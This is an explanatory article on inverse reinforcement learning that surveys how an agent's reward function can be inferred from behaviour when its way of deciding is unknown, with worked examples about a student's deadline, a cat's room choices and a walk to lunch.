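# Inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour when its way of deciding is unknown

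## The problem: two unknowns behind one pattern of behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's objective from its actions over many steps. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. Economists and cognitive scientists study the same problem under other names. The inference always requires an account of how the agent gets from its objective to its actions. Most methods assume that the agent does whatever best serves its objective, apart from random slips. People often don't act this way, and then the observer has to infer both the objective and the way of deciding from one record of behaviour.

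In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difficulty with a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Several explanations fit this behaviour. The most natural is that the student underestimated the time needed, a common error known as the planning fallacy. Another is that the student overestimated the time and would have liked to finish even later. An observer who assumes that the student cares far more about tonight than about next month may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. Shah and colleagues remark that a machine trying to help based on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

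### The decision problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, a model of choice over time under uncertainty. A simplified version of the student's case has all the parts of such a process. It is Monday morning, the paper lacks one section, and the deadline is Wednesday.

A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In this example, it consists of the day and whether the section is finished. The *actions* on Monday and Tuesday are to write or to rest, and on Wednesday the student hands in whatever there is. *Transition probabilities*, $T(s' \mid s,a)$, give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. We assume that a day of writing finishes the section with probability one half and that resting leaves it unchanged. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later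 rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 per day, a reward of 10 tomorrow is worth 9 today. Discounting hardly matters over three days, so we set $\gamma$ to 1.

The *reward function* $R(s,a)$ represents the agent's objective by assigning each state and action a number for how much the agent values taking that action in that state. Suppose the student values a free Monday at 2 (the weather is good), a free Tuesday at 1, writing at 0, and handing in a finished paper at 10. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that chooses the agent's action in every state, possibly at random. The student's policy is to rest on Monday and, if the section is still unfinished, to write on Tuesday.

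Two functions measure how well things stand. The value $V$ of a policy in a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

$$V_R^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

The function $Q$ gives the value of a single action, on the supposition that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q_R(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q_R(s',a')$$

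This second formula is a form of the Bellman equation, and we can solve it by working backwards from the end. If the section is still unfinished on Tuesday, writing has an even chance of earning the 10, so its $Q$ is 5, while resting has a $Q$ of 1. If the section is already finished, the student can rest and then hand it in, for a total of 11. Writing on Monday therefore leads to 11 half the time and 5 the other half, so its $Q$ is 8. Resting on Monday gives 2 immediately and an expected 5 later, so its $Q$ is 7.

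The student's policy thus has a value of 7 on Monday morning, when the best policy has a value of 8. The shortfall is the policy's *regret*:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)=V_R^{*}(s)-V_R^{\pi}(s)$$

where $V_R^{*}$ is the value of the best policy. Here it is 1. Regret always depends on the reward function by which one measures it. Had the student valued the free Monday at 4, resting would have come to 9, and the same policy would have had no regret at all.

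### Planner and decomposition

What is still missing is a formal object for the way of deciding. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, supply one by treating the agent's whole decision procedure as a function. They call it the *planner*. It takes a reward function and returns a policy,

$$p:\mathcal{R}\to\Pi,$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible reward functions and $\Pi$ the set of policies. A perfect optimiser is one planner, and someone who never looks past tomorrow is another. All of the agent's rationality and all of its biases go into $p$. So do its mistaken beliefs about the world, at least in the version of the problem used here. The observer's task is then to find a planner and a reward function such that

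$$p(R)=\pi,$$

with $\pi$ the policy that the agent in fact follows. Any pair that satisfies the equation is a *decomposition* of the policy.

To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and the policy perfectly, with no noise or shortage of data. The observer can then predict every action and would learn nothing from watching longer. But the observer still has only the output of an unknown function (the agent's way of deciding) applied to an unknown input (its objective).

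The student's policy, "rest on Monday, write on Tuesday if need be", can be decomposed in at least two ways. In one, the student is overconfident and thinks a day's writing has a 90% chance of finishing the section. In another, the student is realistic and knows the chance is 50%. In both cases, the student picks the action that looks better on Monday.

| Student | Worth of a free Monday | Writing or resting on Monday, as the student reckons it | Writing or resting on Monday, at the true odds |
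|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 2 | 10.8 or 11 | 8 or 7 |
| Realistic | 4 | 8 or 9 | 8 or 9 |

Both students rest on Monday and write on Tuesday, so we couldn't tell them apart from a record of their days. But a friend who wants to help should tell the overconfident student to start at once and leave the realistic one alone, because the realistic student would lose a point of value by following the same advice.

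With only these two candidates, the observer at least knows the possible answers. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if the planner can be any function, every reward function is part of some decomposition of every policy.

Shah and colleagues use a slightly richer planner, which takes a description of the environment as well as a reward function and returns a probability for each action rather than a single choice. Because the environment is an input, they can assume that a person plans in the same way in different environments, which a planner tied to one environment cannot express. They call this a strong assumption, since people may have different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

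### Why the policy is not enough

An observer who only wants a machine to do what a person does in the same circumstances needs only the person's policy, not their reward function. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observes that even when imitators do infer a reward function, it need not match the person's real intentions, so long as it improves the imitation. But if the observer wants to understand the person, a reward function that yields the right actions for the wrong reasons is a failure.

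The need to know an agent's objective is clearest when an assistant is trying to help the agent. An assistant that copied the overconfident student would also start late, because nothing in the student's policy distinguishes the mistakes from the rest of the behaviour. To do better by the student's own standards, the assistant has to know what the student is trying to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann give this as a reason to prefer a reward function to a policy, and add that a reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task.

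Telling the two explanations apart also matters for prediction. Suppose someone shows both students reliable figures on how fast they write. The overconfident student then starts on Monday, while the realistic one changes nothing. Because their policies were identical, nobody could have predicted this difference from the policies alone.

Economists meet this problem whenever a government considers a policy it has not tried before. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work in economics and machine learning, give the example of Denmark. The country has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past purchases give hardly any direct evidence of how buyers would respond to a lower one. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences and computed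 how people with those preferences would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The preferences are also needed to conclude that citizens would be better off, which purchase data alone cannot show.

All of this depends on having found the right reward function. Rawat and Rust warn that such forecasts rest on hard-to-check assumptions about preferences and beliefs. A driving system with a badly inferred reward function may do well in the city where its makers collected the data and fail on country roads. An observer who gets $R$ wrong may do no better than one who copied the policy, and may do worse because they trust the result.

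### Where the problem comes from

Economists were inferring preferences from choices long before computer scientists were. Under revealed preference theory, a shopper who takes apples when she could have had pears for the same money shows that she prefers apples. Skalse relates IRL to this idea because both infer preferences from behaviour. The inference is valid only if shoppers choose what they prefer, so economists took the planner as given. Control engineers had their own version of the problem. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked when a given linear controller is optimal for some cost function.

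Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, extended the economic approach to decisions over time by studying Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher had to decide, for each bus, whether to keep the engine or put in a rebuilt one. Replacement cost about $8,000 on average, while waiting risked a breakdown, with towing, repairs and annoyed passengers. Rust had about ten years of monthly mileage and replacement records. Earlier researchers had started from the costs and derived the best replacement rule. Rust described his own work as the "inverse" problem because he started from the replacements and inferred the costs, including what Zurcher thought a lost passenger's goodwill was worth.

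Rust assumed as a working hypothesis that Zurcher's decisions were optimal, because Zurcher had had more than twenty years to learn from experience and presumably wanted to keep his job. No simple rule based on mileage fitted every decision, but Rust attributed the remaining variation to things that Zurcher could see and the researcher could not, such as the state of a particular engine, rather than to error. Economists who followed him have mostly done the same.

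Rust did test the planner in a limited way. He compared a Zurcher who looked far ahead, with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, to a short-sighted one who gave the future no weight, and chose the costs for each that made the records most likely. He concluded that the data clearly rejected the short-sighted version, but the evidence was weaker than that. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, went back to the raw data for a group of 37 buses. The test in Rust's paper gave a p-value of 0.053, which rose to 0.078 after Ferrall corrected errors in the processing of the mileage data. Neither is low enough to reject the short-sighted version at the customary 5 per cent level. So 4,292 monthly observations of one man making one kind of decision could barely distinguish two very different planners.

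Stuart Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998) brought the problem into machine learning, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell thought a machine could learn a skill by inferring an expert's objective, and a scientist could find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. They defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", so the problem statement itself assumes an optimal planner. Even with that assumption, they found that many reward functions fit the same policy, and they had to add rules of thumb to choose among them.

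Cognitive scientists approached the problem through a theory of how people make sense of one another. In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that an onlooker has a model of how a rational person plans and runs it backwards, from the action to the goal, which they called inverse planning. As Rawat and Rust recount, later versions let the person act on false beliefs, so that the onlooker infers the belief along with the goal. For example, a man who walks to a shop that has closed for the day presumably wants something from it and doesn't know the hours. These versions still assume that the person plans sensibly given those beliefs.

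None of these founding works left the way of deciding fully open. Rust tried two values of one parameter, and researchers in inverse planning let beliefs vary. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues published machine-learning work that inferred an agent's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. Armstrong and Mindermann then posed the question without restricting the planner, and Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data with a neural network. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents with limited rationality, or on telling whether such agents fall short because they cannot optimise or because they hold irrational beliefs.

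## Recovering the objective when the way of deciding is assumed

If the observer knows the planner, the only unknown in the equation $p(R)=\pi$ is the reward function $R$. Most researchers in the field work on this version of the problem, and any method that considers several planners has to solve it once for each. More than one reward function still satisfies the equation. How far the observer can narrow them down depends on the planner, and an agent that sometimes errs reveals more about its reward function than one that never does.

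### An agent that never errs

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed a perfect optimiser and characterised every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition from the Bellman equation. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that $R$ is a list with one number per state. Relabel the actions so that $a_1$ is whatever the agent does in each state, and let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. Because the agent always takes $a_1$, its values satisfy $V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V$, which gives

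$$V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R.$$

The policy is optimal if the agent can never gain by taking some other action once and then going back to $a_1$. The reward in the current state is the same whatever the agent does, so only the value of the next state matters, and $P_{a_1}V$ must be at least as large as $P_aV$ in every state. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every } a\neq a_1.$$

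For example, a cat in a two-room flat chooses every hour where to spend the next, and it always chooses the sunny room over the kitchen. The condition then reduces to $R_{\text{sun}}\ge R_{\text{kitchen}}$, as one would expect.

A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because an agent that cares about nothing has no reason to act differently. Any constant passes too. To get a useful answer, Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the observed action beats the next best by the widest margin. They maximised

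$$\sum_s \min_{a\neq a_1}\big[(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\big]_s-\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|$$

subject to the condition above and a cap $R_{\max}$ on the size of any reward. The term with $\lambda$ favours reward functions that are zero in most states. For the cat, the expression is $2(R_{\text{sun}}-R_{\text{kitchen}})-\lambda(|R_{\text{sun}}|+|R_{\text{kitchen}}|)$. With $\lambda$ below 2, the solution is $R_{\max}$ for the sunny room and $-R_{\max}$ for the kitchen. So the observer concludes that the cat loathes the kitchen, although it may like the kitchen well enough, and the strength of the loathing comes entirely from the cap that the observer chose.

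This doesn't matter much for imitation. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform almost as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, without recovering that function. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars, then any policy that accumulates the same expected amount of each feature as the expert earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights.

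The margin also requires an expert who beats every alternative. According to Rawat and Rust, Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected to this in 2010 because real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the features always miss something the expert cared about.

### Agents that choose at random

The simplest noisy planner is the Boltzmann-rational one, which chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

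$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q_R(s,a))}{\sum_{b}\exp(\beta\,Q_R(s,b))}.$$

When $\beta$ is zero the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a perfect optimiser. For the student with the unfinished paper, $Q$ on Monday was 8 for writing and 7 for resting. With $\beta=1$, a Boltzmann-rational student would rest on 27% of such Mondays. On Tuesday, with the section still unfinished, $Q$ was 5 for writing and 1 for resting, and the student would rest only 2% of the time, because a mistake becomes less likely as the gap in $Q$ grows.

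In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used this formula as a likelihood, in a method called Bayesian IRL. The observer starts with a prior probability for each reward function and multiplies it by the probability of the recorded actions:

$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_t \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q_R(s_t,a_t))}{\sum_b\exp(\beta\,Q_R(s_t,b))}.$$

Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that a free Monday is worth 2 or 4 to the student. The student rests with probability 27% in the first case and 73% in the second, so seeing one Monday of rest makes the odds 2.7 to 1 in favour of 4, and seeing three makes them 20 to 1. With a realistic number of states, there are too many reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from the posterior instead. They also showed that Ng and Russell's margin method amounts to choosing the most probable reward function under a prior in which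 most rewards are close to zero.

Ziebart and colleagues came to a similar formula from another direction, with a method called maximum causal entropy IRL. They supposed that the observer knows only how much of each feature the agent accumulates on average. Many policies would produce those averages, and they selected the most random one, so as to assume no more than the data require. Solving this constrained problem yields one multiplier per feature, and the multipliers serve as the weights of a reward function. The policy that results is

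$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a),$$

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

This is the "soft" Bellman equation, which replaces the maximum in the ordinary equation with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a slightly larger quantity. Bayesian IRL uses the ordinary $Q$, so its agent makes mistakes today but expects to act perfectly from tomorrow. The difference is usually small. A student who follows the soft equation rests on 24% of Mondays, compared with 27% under the ordinary one, mainly because finishing early leaves two nearly equal options for Tuesday, and having both raises the soft value.

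Economists have a third account of randomness, called dynamic discrete choice, which dates back to Rust's work on bus engines. In every period, each action carries an extra reward $\varepsilon(a)$, positive or negative, that only the agent can see. The agent picks the best action without error. Economists usually assume that these extra rewards are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest value in a sample.

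### Why two of these models are the same

Rawat and Rust show that maximum causal entropy and dynamic discrete choice with Gumbel shocks give the same choice probabilities. Kang (2026) writes out the full three-step proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*.

The first case is an agent that likes randomness for its own sake. In a given state it picks probabilities $q_a$ to maximise $\sum_a q_aQ_a-\sum_a q_a\log q_a$, where the second term is the entropy of its choice. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\eta$ to make the probabilities add up to one, gives $Q_a-\log q_a-1-\eta=0$, so $q_a$ is proportional to $e^{Q_a}$. Substituting this back into the expression gives its maximum in that state, $\log\sum_a e^{Q_a}$.

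Now take an agent with Gumbel shocks. Each shock is below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-(x+c)})$, where the constant $c\approx0.577$ makes the average shock zero. Write $S=\sum_b e^{Q_b}$. The probability that every option $Q_b+\varepsilon(b)$ is below $x$ is the product of the separate probabilities, $\exp(-S\,e^{-(x+c)})$. This is the original distribution moved up by $\log S$, so the best available option is worth $\log S$ on average. The probability that action $a$ is the best one is

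$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{Q_a}e^{-(x+c)}\exp\!\big(-S\,e^{-(x+c)}\big)\,dx=\frac{e^{Q_a}}{S}.$$

Given the same $Q$, both agents choose with the same probabilities and assign the same value to the state. They do have the same $Q$, because each agent's $Q$ solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution. The solution is unique because each application of the equation multiplies the distance between any two candidates by at most $\gamma$. The same reward function therefore leads both agents to the same policy and the same records.

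The two agents still have different motives. In the economists' model, a student who rests on Monday has made no mistake, because the weather was good enough to justify it. In Bayesian IRL, the same rest is a mistake that loses a point. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention a 2015 result by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, who derived the same formula for a person who has to give something up to get information about the options, though only for a single choice. An observer who wants to measure regret has to decide which of these explanations is true, and even a perfect fit to the formula won't settle that.

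### What the choices reveal

Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b),$$

in units where $\beta=1$. The policy therefore fixes the differences in value between actions in the same state. It leaves the overall level of each state open, and this is where potential shaping comes in. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and change the reward to

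$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over a whole sequence of states, the agent loses on leaving each state what it gained on entering it, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This shifts the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour.

Suppose the cat gets a reward of 2 for an hour in the sunny room and 0 for an hour in the kitchen, with $\gamma=0.5$. We then shape the reward with $\Phi=0$ for the sunny room and $\Phi=4$ for the kitchen.

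| Cat is in | Cat chooses | Reward | Shaped reward | $Q$ | $Q$ after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny room | Sunny room | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Sunny room | Kitchen | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Kitchen | Sunny room | 0 | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Kitchen | Kitchen | 0 | −2 | 1 | −3 |

Under the shaped reward, the cat earns the most reward by walking from the sunny room into the kitchen. But in each room the two $Q$ values still differ by 1, so the cat chooses the sunny room 73% of the time under either reward function.

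Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) and Haoyang Cao and colleagues (2021) with proving that shaping is the only ambiguity under the soft planner when the reward depends on the state and action. Skalse finds a second ambiguity when the reward may also depend on the next state. Behaviour then reveals only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes, so an even chance of 10 or 0 looks the same as a certain reward of 5. Skalse proves that these two ambiguities are the only ones under both the Boltzmann-rational and the soft planner.

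None of this does any harm as long as the environment stays the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that an observer can use the logarithm of the policy as a stand-in for the reward and still get the difference in value between any two policies right. For the cat, the stand-in is $\log 0.73=-0.31$ for choosing the sunny room and $\log 0.27=-1.31$ for choosing the kitchen. If the cat starts in the sunny room, always choosing that room is worth 4 under the original reward, and always choosing the kitchen is worth 2. Under the stand-in, they are worth −0.63 and −2.63, which also differ by 2. Regret is also a difference in value, so the cat's regret is 0.54 under either reward. If the cat's visits to the kitchen are mistakes, an observer who knows the planner can work out how much value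 they lose and which policy would avoid them.

The same observer learns far less from a cat that never errs. Skalse explains that under strict optimality, one can choose any value for each state, then set the rewards so that the agent's actions achieve exactly those values and all other actions fall short by any amount. If a cat never enters the kitchen, the observer cannot tell whether it finds the kitchen slightly dull or unbearable. If it goes there 27% of the time, however, the observer can infer that the difference in $Q$ is 1, and if it goes there 5% of the time, that the difference is about 3. Skalse proves that optimal behaviour cannot guarantee a correct ranking of all policies except in a world with one state and two actions. The observer cannot even identify the set of best policies if the agent has several equally good actions and, out of habit, takes only some of them.

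But these differences are in units of the agent's own noise. Only the product of $\beta$ and the reward enters the choice probabilities, so doubling both how much a cat cares and how erratic it is leaves its behaviour unchanged. The observer therefore cannot compare the strength of two agents' desires without knowing, from something other than behaviour, how noisy each agent is. Van der Laan and colleagues fix the noise at 1 by convention, as most researchers do.

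### The discount factor

So far the observer has known the discount factor $\gamma$. The stand-in reward proves that a policy alone cannot reveal it. If $R(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$, then the soft value of every state is $\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\log 1=0$. The future value is zero however heavily the agent discounts it, so the same reward function explains the policy for every $\gamma$. Rawat and Rust report that Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord (2020) recovered the discount factor by restricting the reward function. Likewise, Rust had to assume a simple formula for the costs to test whether Zurcher was short-sighted.

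A reward function learned with one discount factor can be badly wrong with another. If the cat's reward is shaped with $\Phi=-10$ for the kitchen instead of 4, staying in the sunny room still earns 2, walking to the kitchen earns −3, returning from the kitchen earns 10, and staying there earns 5. With $\gamma=0.5$, the cat behaves as before. With $\gamma=0.9$, a cat that starts in the sunny room does best to move to the kitchen and stay there, which earns a total of 42, compared with 20 for staying in the sunny room. Under the original reward, a cat with $\gamma=0.9$ would still prefer the sunny room. Skalse proves that the observer cannot rule out such reversals however close the two discount factors are, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next.

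People probably don't have a constant discount factor. Behavioural scientists often find that human choices fit *hyperbolic* discounting better, where a reward $t$ steps away has a weight of $1/(1+kt)$ and impatience is strongest for short delays. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person who can buy a gym membership for −1, then exercise for −16, and then enjoy the benefits for 30. With $k=1$, the plan is initially worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$, so it looks better than going home for 0. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so going home looks better.

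Knowing the discount function therefore doesn't determine what the person does. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership expecting to use it, then goes home instead of exercising. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and never buys the membership. All three have the same reward function and discounting but behave differently, so they count as three different planners.

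Skalse and Abate also study noisy versions of these planners. If the planner is naive or sophisticated, the observer can recover the reward function up to a modified form of potential shaping, which has no simple formula and which the observer has to compute backwards from the last step. For all three planners, they prove that in almost any environment with a fixed end, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies for an agent that discounts at a constant rate $\gamma$. The exception is when the agent's discount factor for the first step equals $\gamma$. So a coach who knows exactly how the gym-goer decides still can't work out from behaviour alone what a more consistent version of that person would do. The theorem establishes that a misleading counterpart exists among all possible reward functions, but not how often an observer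 with sensible prior beliefs would settle on one.

### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Potential shaping can also lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes. Suppose the kitchen door jams, so a cat in the sunny room that chooses the kitchen pushes at the door and stays where it is. Under the original reward, the cat gets 2 for the hour whether it pushes or not, so it should push half the time. An observer who had learned the first shaped reward, as a number for each room and choice, would expect a reward of 4 for pushing and 2 for lying still, and would predict that the cat pushes 88% of the time.

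Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In Kang's account, the choice probabilities give the differences in $Q$ between the anchor and every other action. The state values are then the only unknowns in the soft Bellman equation for the anchor action, which has a single solution. From those values, the observer can calculate every remaining reward. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that leaves the agent's preferences unrestricted, whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair, as the jammed door example shows. If the observer assumes that choosing the kitchen is always worth 0, the method returns a reward of 1 for choosing the sunny room.

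| Reward function | Choosing the sunny room in the original flat | Pushing at the jammed door |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 50% |
| Shaped, with $\Phi=4$ for the kitchen | 73% | 88% |
| Anchored, with the kitchen choice at 0 | 73% | 27% |

All three fit the original record perfectly, but only one is right about the new flat. An anchor helps if there is good reason to believe it. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 paper by Lee and colleagues on readers of serialised online fiction, who can stop reading at any point. A reader who has stopped plausibly gets nothing further from the story, so zero is a reasonable reward for leaving.

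Restricting the form of the reward is another option. If the observer knows that the cat cares only about which room it is in, the original behaviour is enough to show that the sunny room is worth 2 more than the kitchen. In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues used such a restriction in a method called adversarial IRL. In one of their simulations, a four-legged robot lost the use of two legs and used the learned reward to develop a crawling gait, while a robot trained by pure imitation failed completely. Kang finds that the theoretical guarantee requires a reward that depends only on the state, predictable transitions, a sufficiently connected environment and perfectly completed training.

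The observer can avoid such assumptions by watching the cat in both flats. Any rival to the true reward function now has to be a shaped version of it under the old transitions $T_1$ and also under the new ones $T_2$. There must be potentials $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ such that

$$\Phi_1(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T_1(s'\mid s,a)\Phi_1(s')=\Phi_2(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T_2(s'\mid s,a)\Phi_2(s')$$

for every state and action. When the cat stays in the sunny room, the transition is the same in both flats, which forces $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ to agree there. When it chooses the kitchen, it arrives in the first flat and stays put in the second, and the equation can hold only if the kitchen has the same potential as the sunny room. The potential is then a constant, so the observer knows the cat's reward function up to a constant that affects nothing. Cao and colleagues proved the general result: two environments are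 enough if their transitions differ sufficiently. According to Rawat and Rust, Paul Rolland and colleagues (2022) found conditions under which a learned reward carries over to new environments even when the observer cannot identify it fully. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that experts who plan over different horizons reveal both the rewards and the discount factors.

These results require the agent to have the same reward function and planner in every environment, and to know how each environment works. A cat that hasn't noticed the door is jammed would push at it as if it still opened, which would mislead the observer. Economists also rarely get to choose the environments they study.

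### Estimating the reward from a limited record

Real observers have only a sample of choices, not the policy. Rust's original method for the bus engines starts with trial values for the costs, solves the Bellman equation for them, computes the likelihood of the record, and repeats this with new values until the likelihood stops rising. The time each solution takes grows with the cube of the number of states. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided most of this work by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and calculating the differences in $Q$ from them. Rawat and Rust describe newer methods, including one by Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), that also avoid modelling the transitions and learn from observed transitions instead. The largest published application they know of is a model of route choice for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and 110 million recorded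 trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of fitting the soft planner. One maximises the likelihood of the observed actions, and the other, min-max IRL, finds the reward function under which the expert falls least short of the best policy, when policies are also given a bonus for entropy. The two are equivalent with unlimited data, but with a finite record they are equivalent only if the environment is deterministic, because random transitions affect them differently. A practical advantage of min-max IRL is that it is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution. Maximising the likelihood over reward functions is not convex in general.

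For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error of min-max IRL falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories, so quadrupling the trajectories halves the typical error in the weights. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in deterministic environments when the model is correct. Their error measure counts each direction in weight space by how strongly it affects behaviour, so the faster rate does not help distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

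van der Laan and colleagues deal with the uncertainty of the final answer. Flexible methods such as neural networks can estimate a policy well, but their small systematic errors carry over into anything the observer computes from it and make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. The paper derives a correction that removes most of this bias. An observer can then put a valid interval around, for instance, how much an agent would gain or lose if someone removed an option from its menu. The interval covers sampling error only, and it takes both the softmax choice rule and the discount factor as given.

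## Choosing the candidate decision procedures

An observer who doesn't know how an agent decides has to start from a list of planners that the agent might be using. Each planner has to be specified precisely enough for the observer to work out what behaviour it would produce. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) builds such a list by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time, such as the maximum, the transition probabilities or the discounting. Most of the planners below are alterations of this kind.

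An example adapted from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows how the planners differ. Ann is walking to lunch. There is a doughnut shop one block from her door. In the other direction, the high street passes a second branch of the shop after two blocks and reaches a vegetarian café after five. A back street reaches the café in six blocks and passes only a noodle bar, three blocks along, which is closed today. Ann values a doughnut at 4 and a meal at the café at 15, and each block takes one time step.

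If Ann is a perfect optimiser with a discount factor of 0.9, the café is worth 8.9 to her by the high street and 8.0 by the back street, and the nearest doughnut is worth 3.6, so she takes the high street to the café every day. If she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$, she sets out along the high street on 71% of days and the back street on 29%, and goes to the nearest doughnut shop on fewer than 1%. As with the student's paper, the more value a mistake loses her, the less often she makes it.

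### Short-sighted and impatient planners

A short-sighted planner counts only the next $h$ rewards. It maximises $Q_h$, where $Q_0=0$ and

$$Q_h(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q_{h-1}(s',a').$$

With $h=3$, Ann considers both doughnut shops but not the café, so she goes to the nearest shop. She would do the same if the café were twice as good. An observer can recognise this planner because changes beyond a certain distance don't affect its choices. Because Ann doesn't consider the café, her choice of a doughnut is no evidence that she dislikes it.

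For hyperbolic discounting, Evans and colleagues define the expected utility of an action recursively:

$$\mathrm{EU}_d(s,a)=\frac{R(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{d+1}(s',a')\big].$$

Here $d$ is how many steps ahead Ann is thinking, and the expectation is over the next state $s'$ and her next action $a'$. She chooses her actions using $\mathrm{EU}_0$, with some Boltzmann noise. The naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict $a'$. The naive agent uses $\mathrm{EU}_{d+1}$, as if she would still evaluate outcomes from today's standpoint, while the sophisticated agent uses $\mathrm{EU}_0$, which is what she will actually use when she chooses $a'$.

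Without noise and with $k=1$, the nearest doughnut is worth $4/2=2$ from Ann's door, the café by the high street $15/6=2.5$, and the café by the back street $15/7=2.1$. A naive Ann therefore takes the high street. When she reaches the second doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 4 and the café, still three blocks away, is worth $15/4=3.75$, so she buys the doughnut. A sophisticated Ann foresees that she would buy that doughnut if she took the high street. It is worth only $4/3=1.3$ from her door, so she takes the back street.

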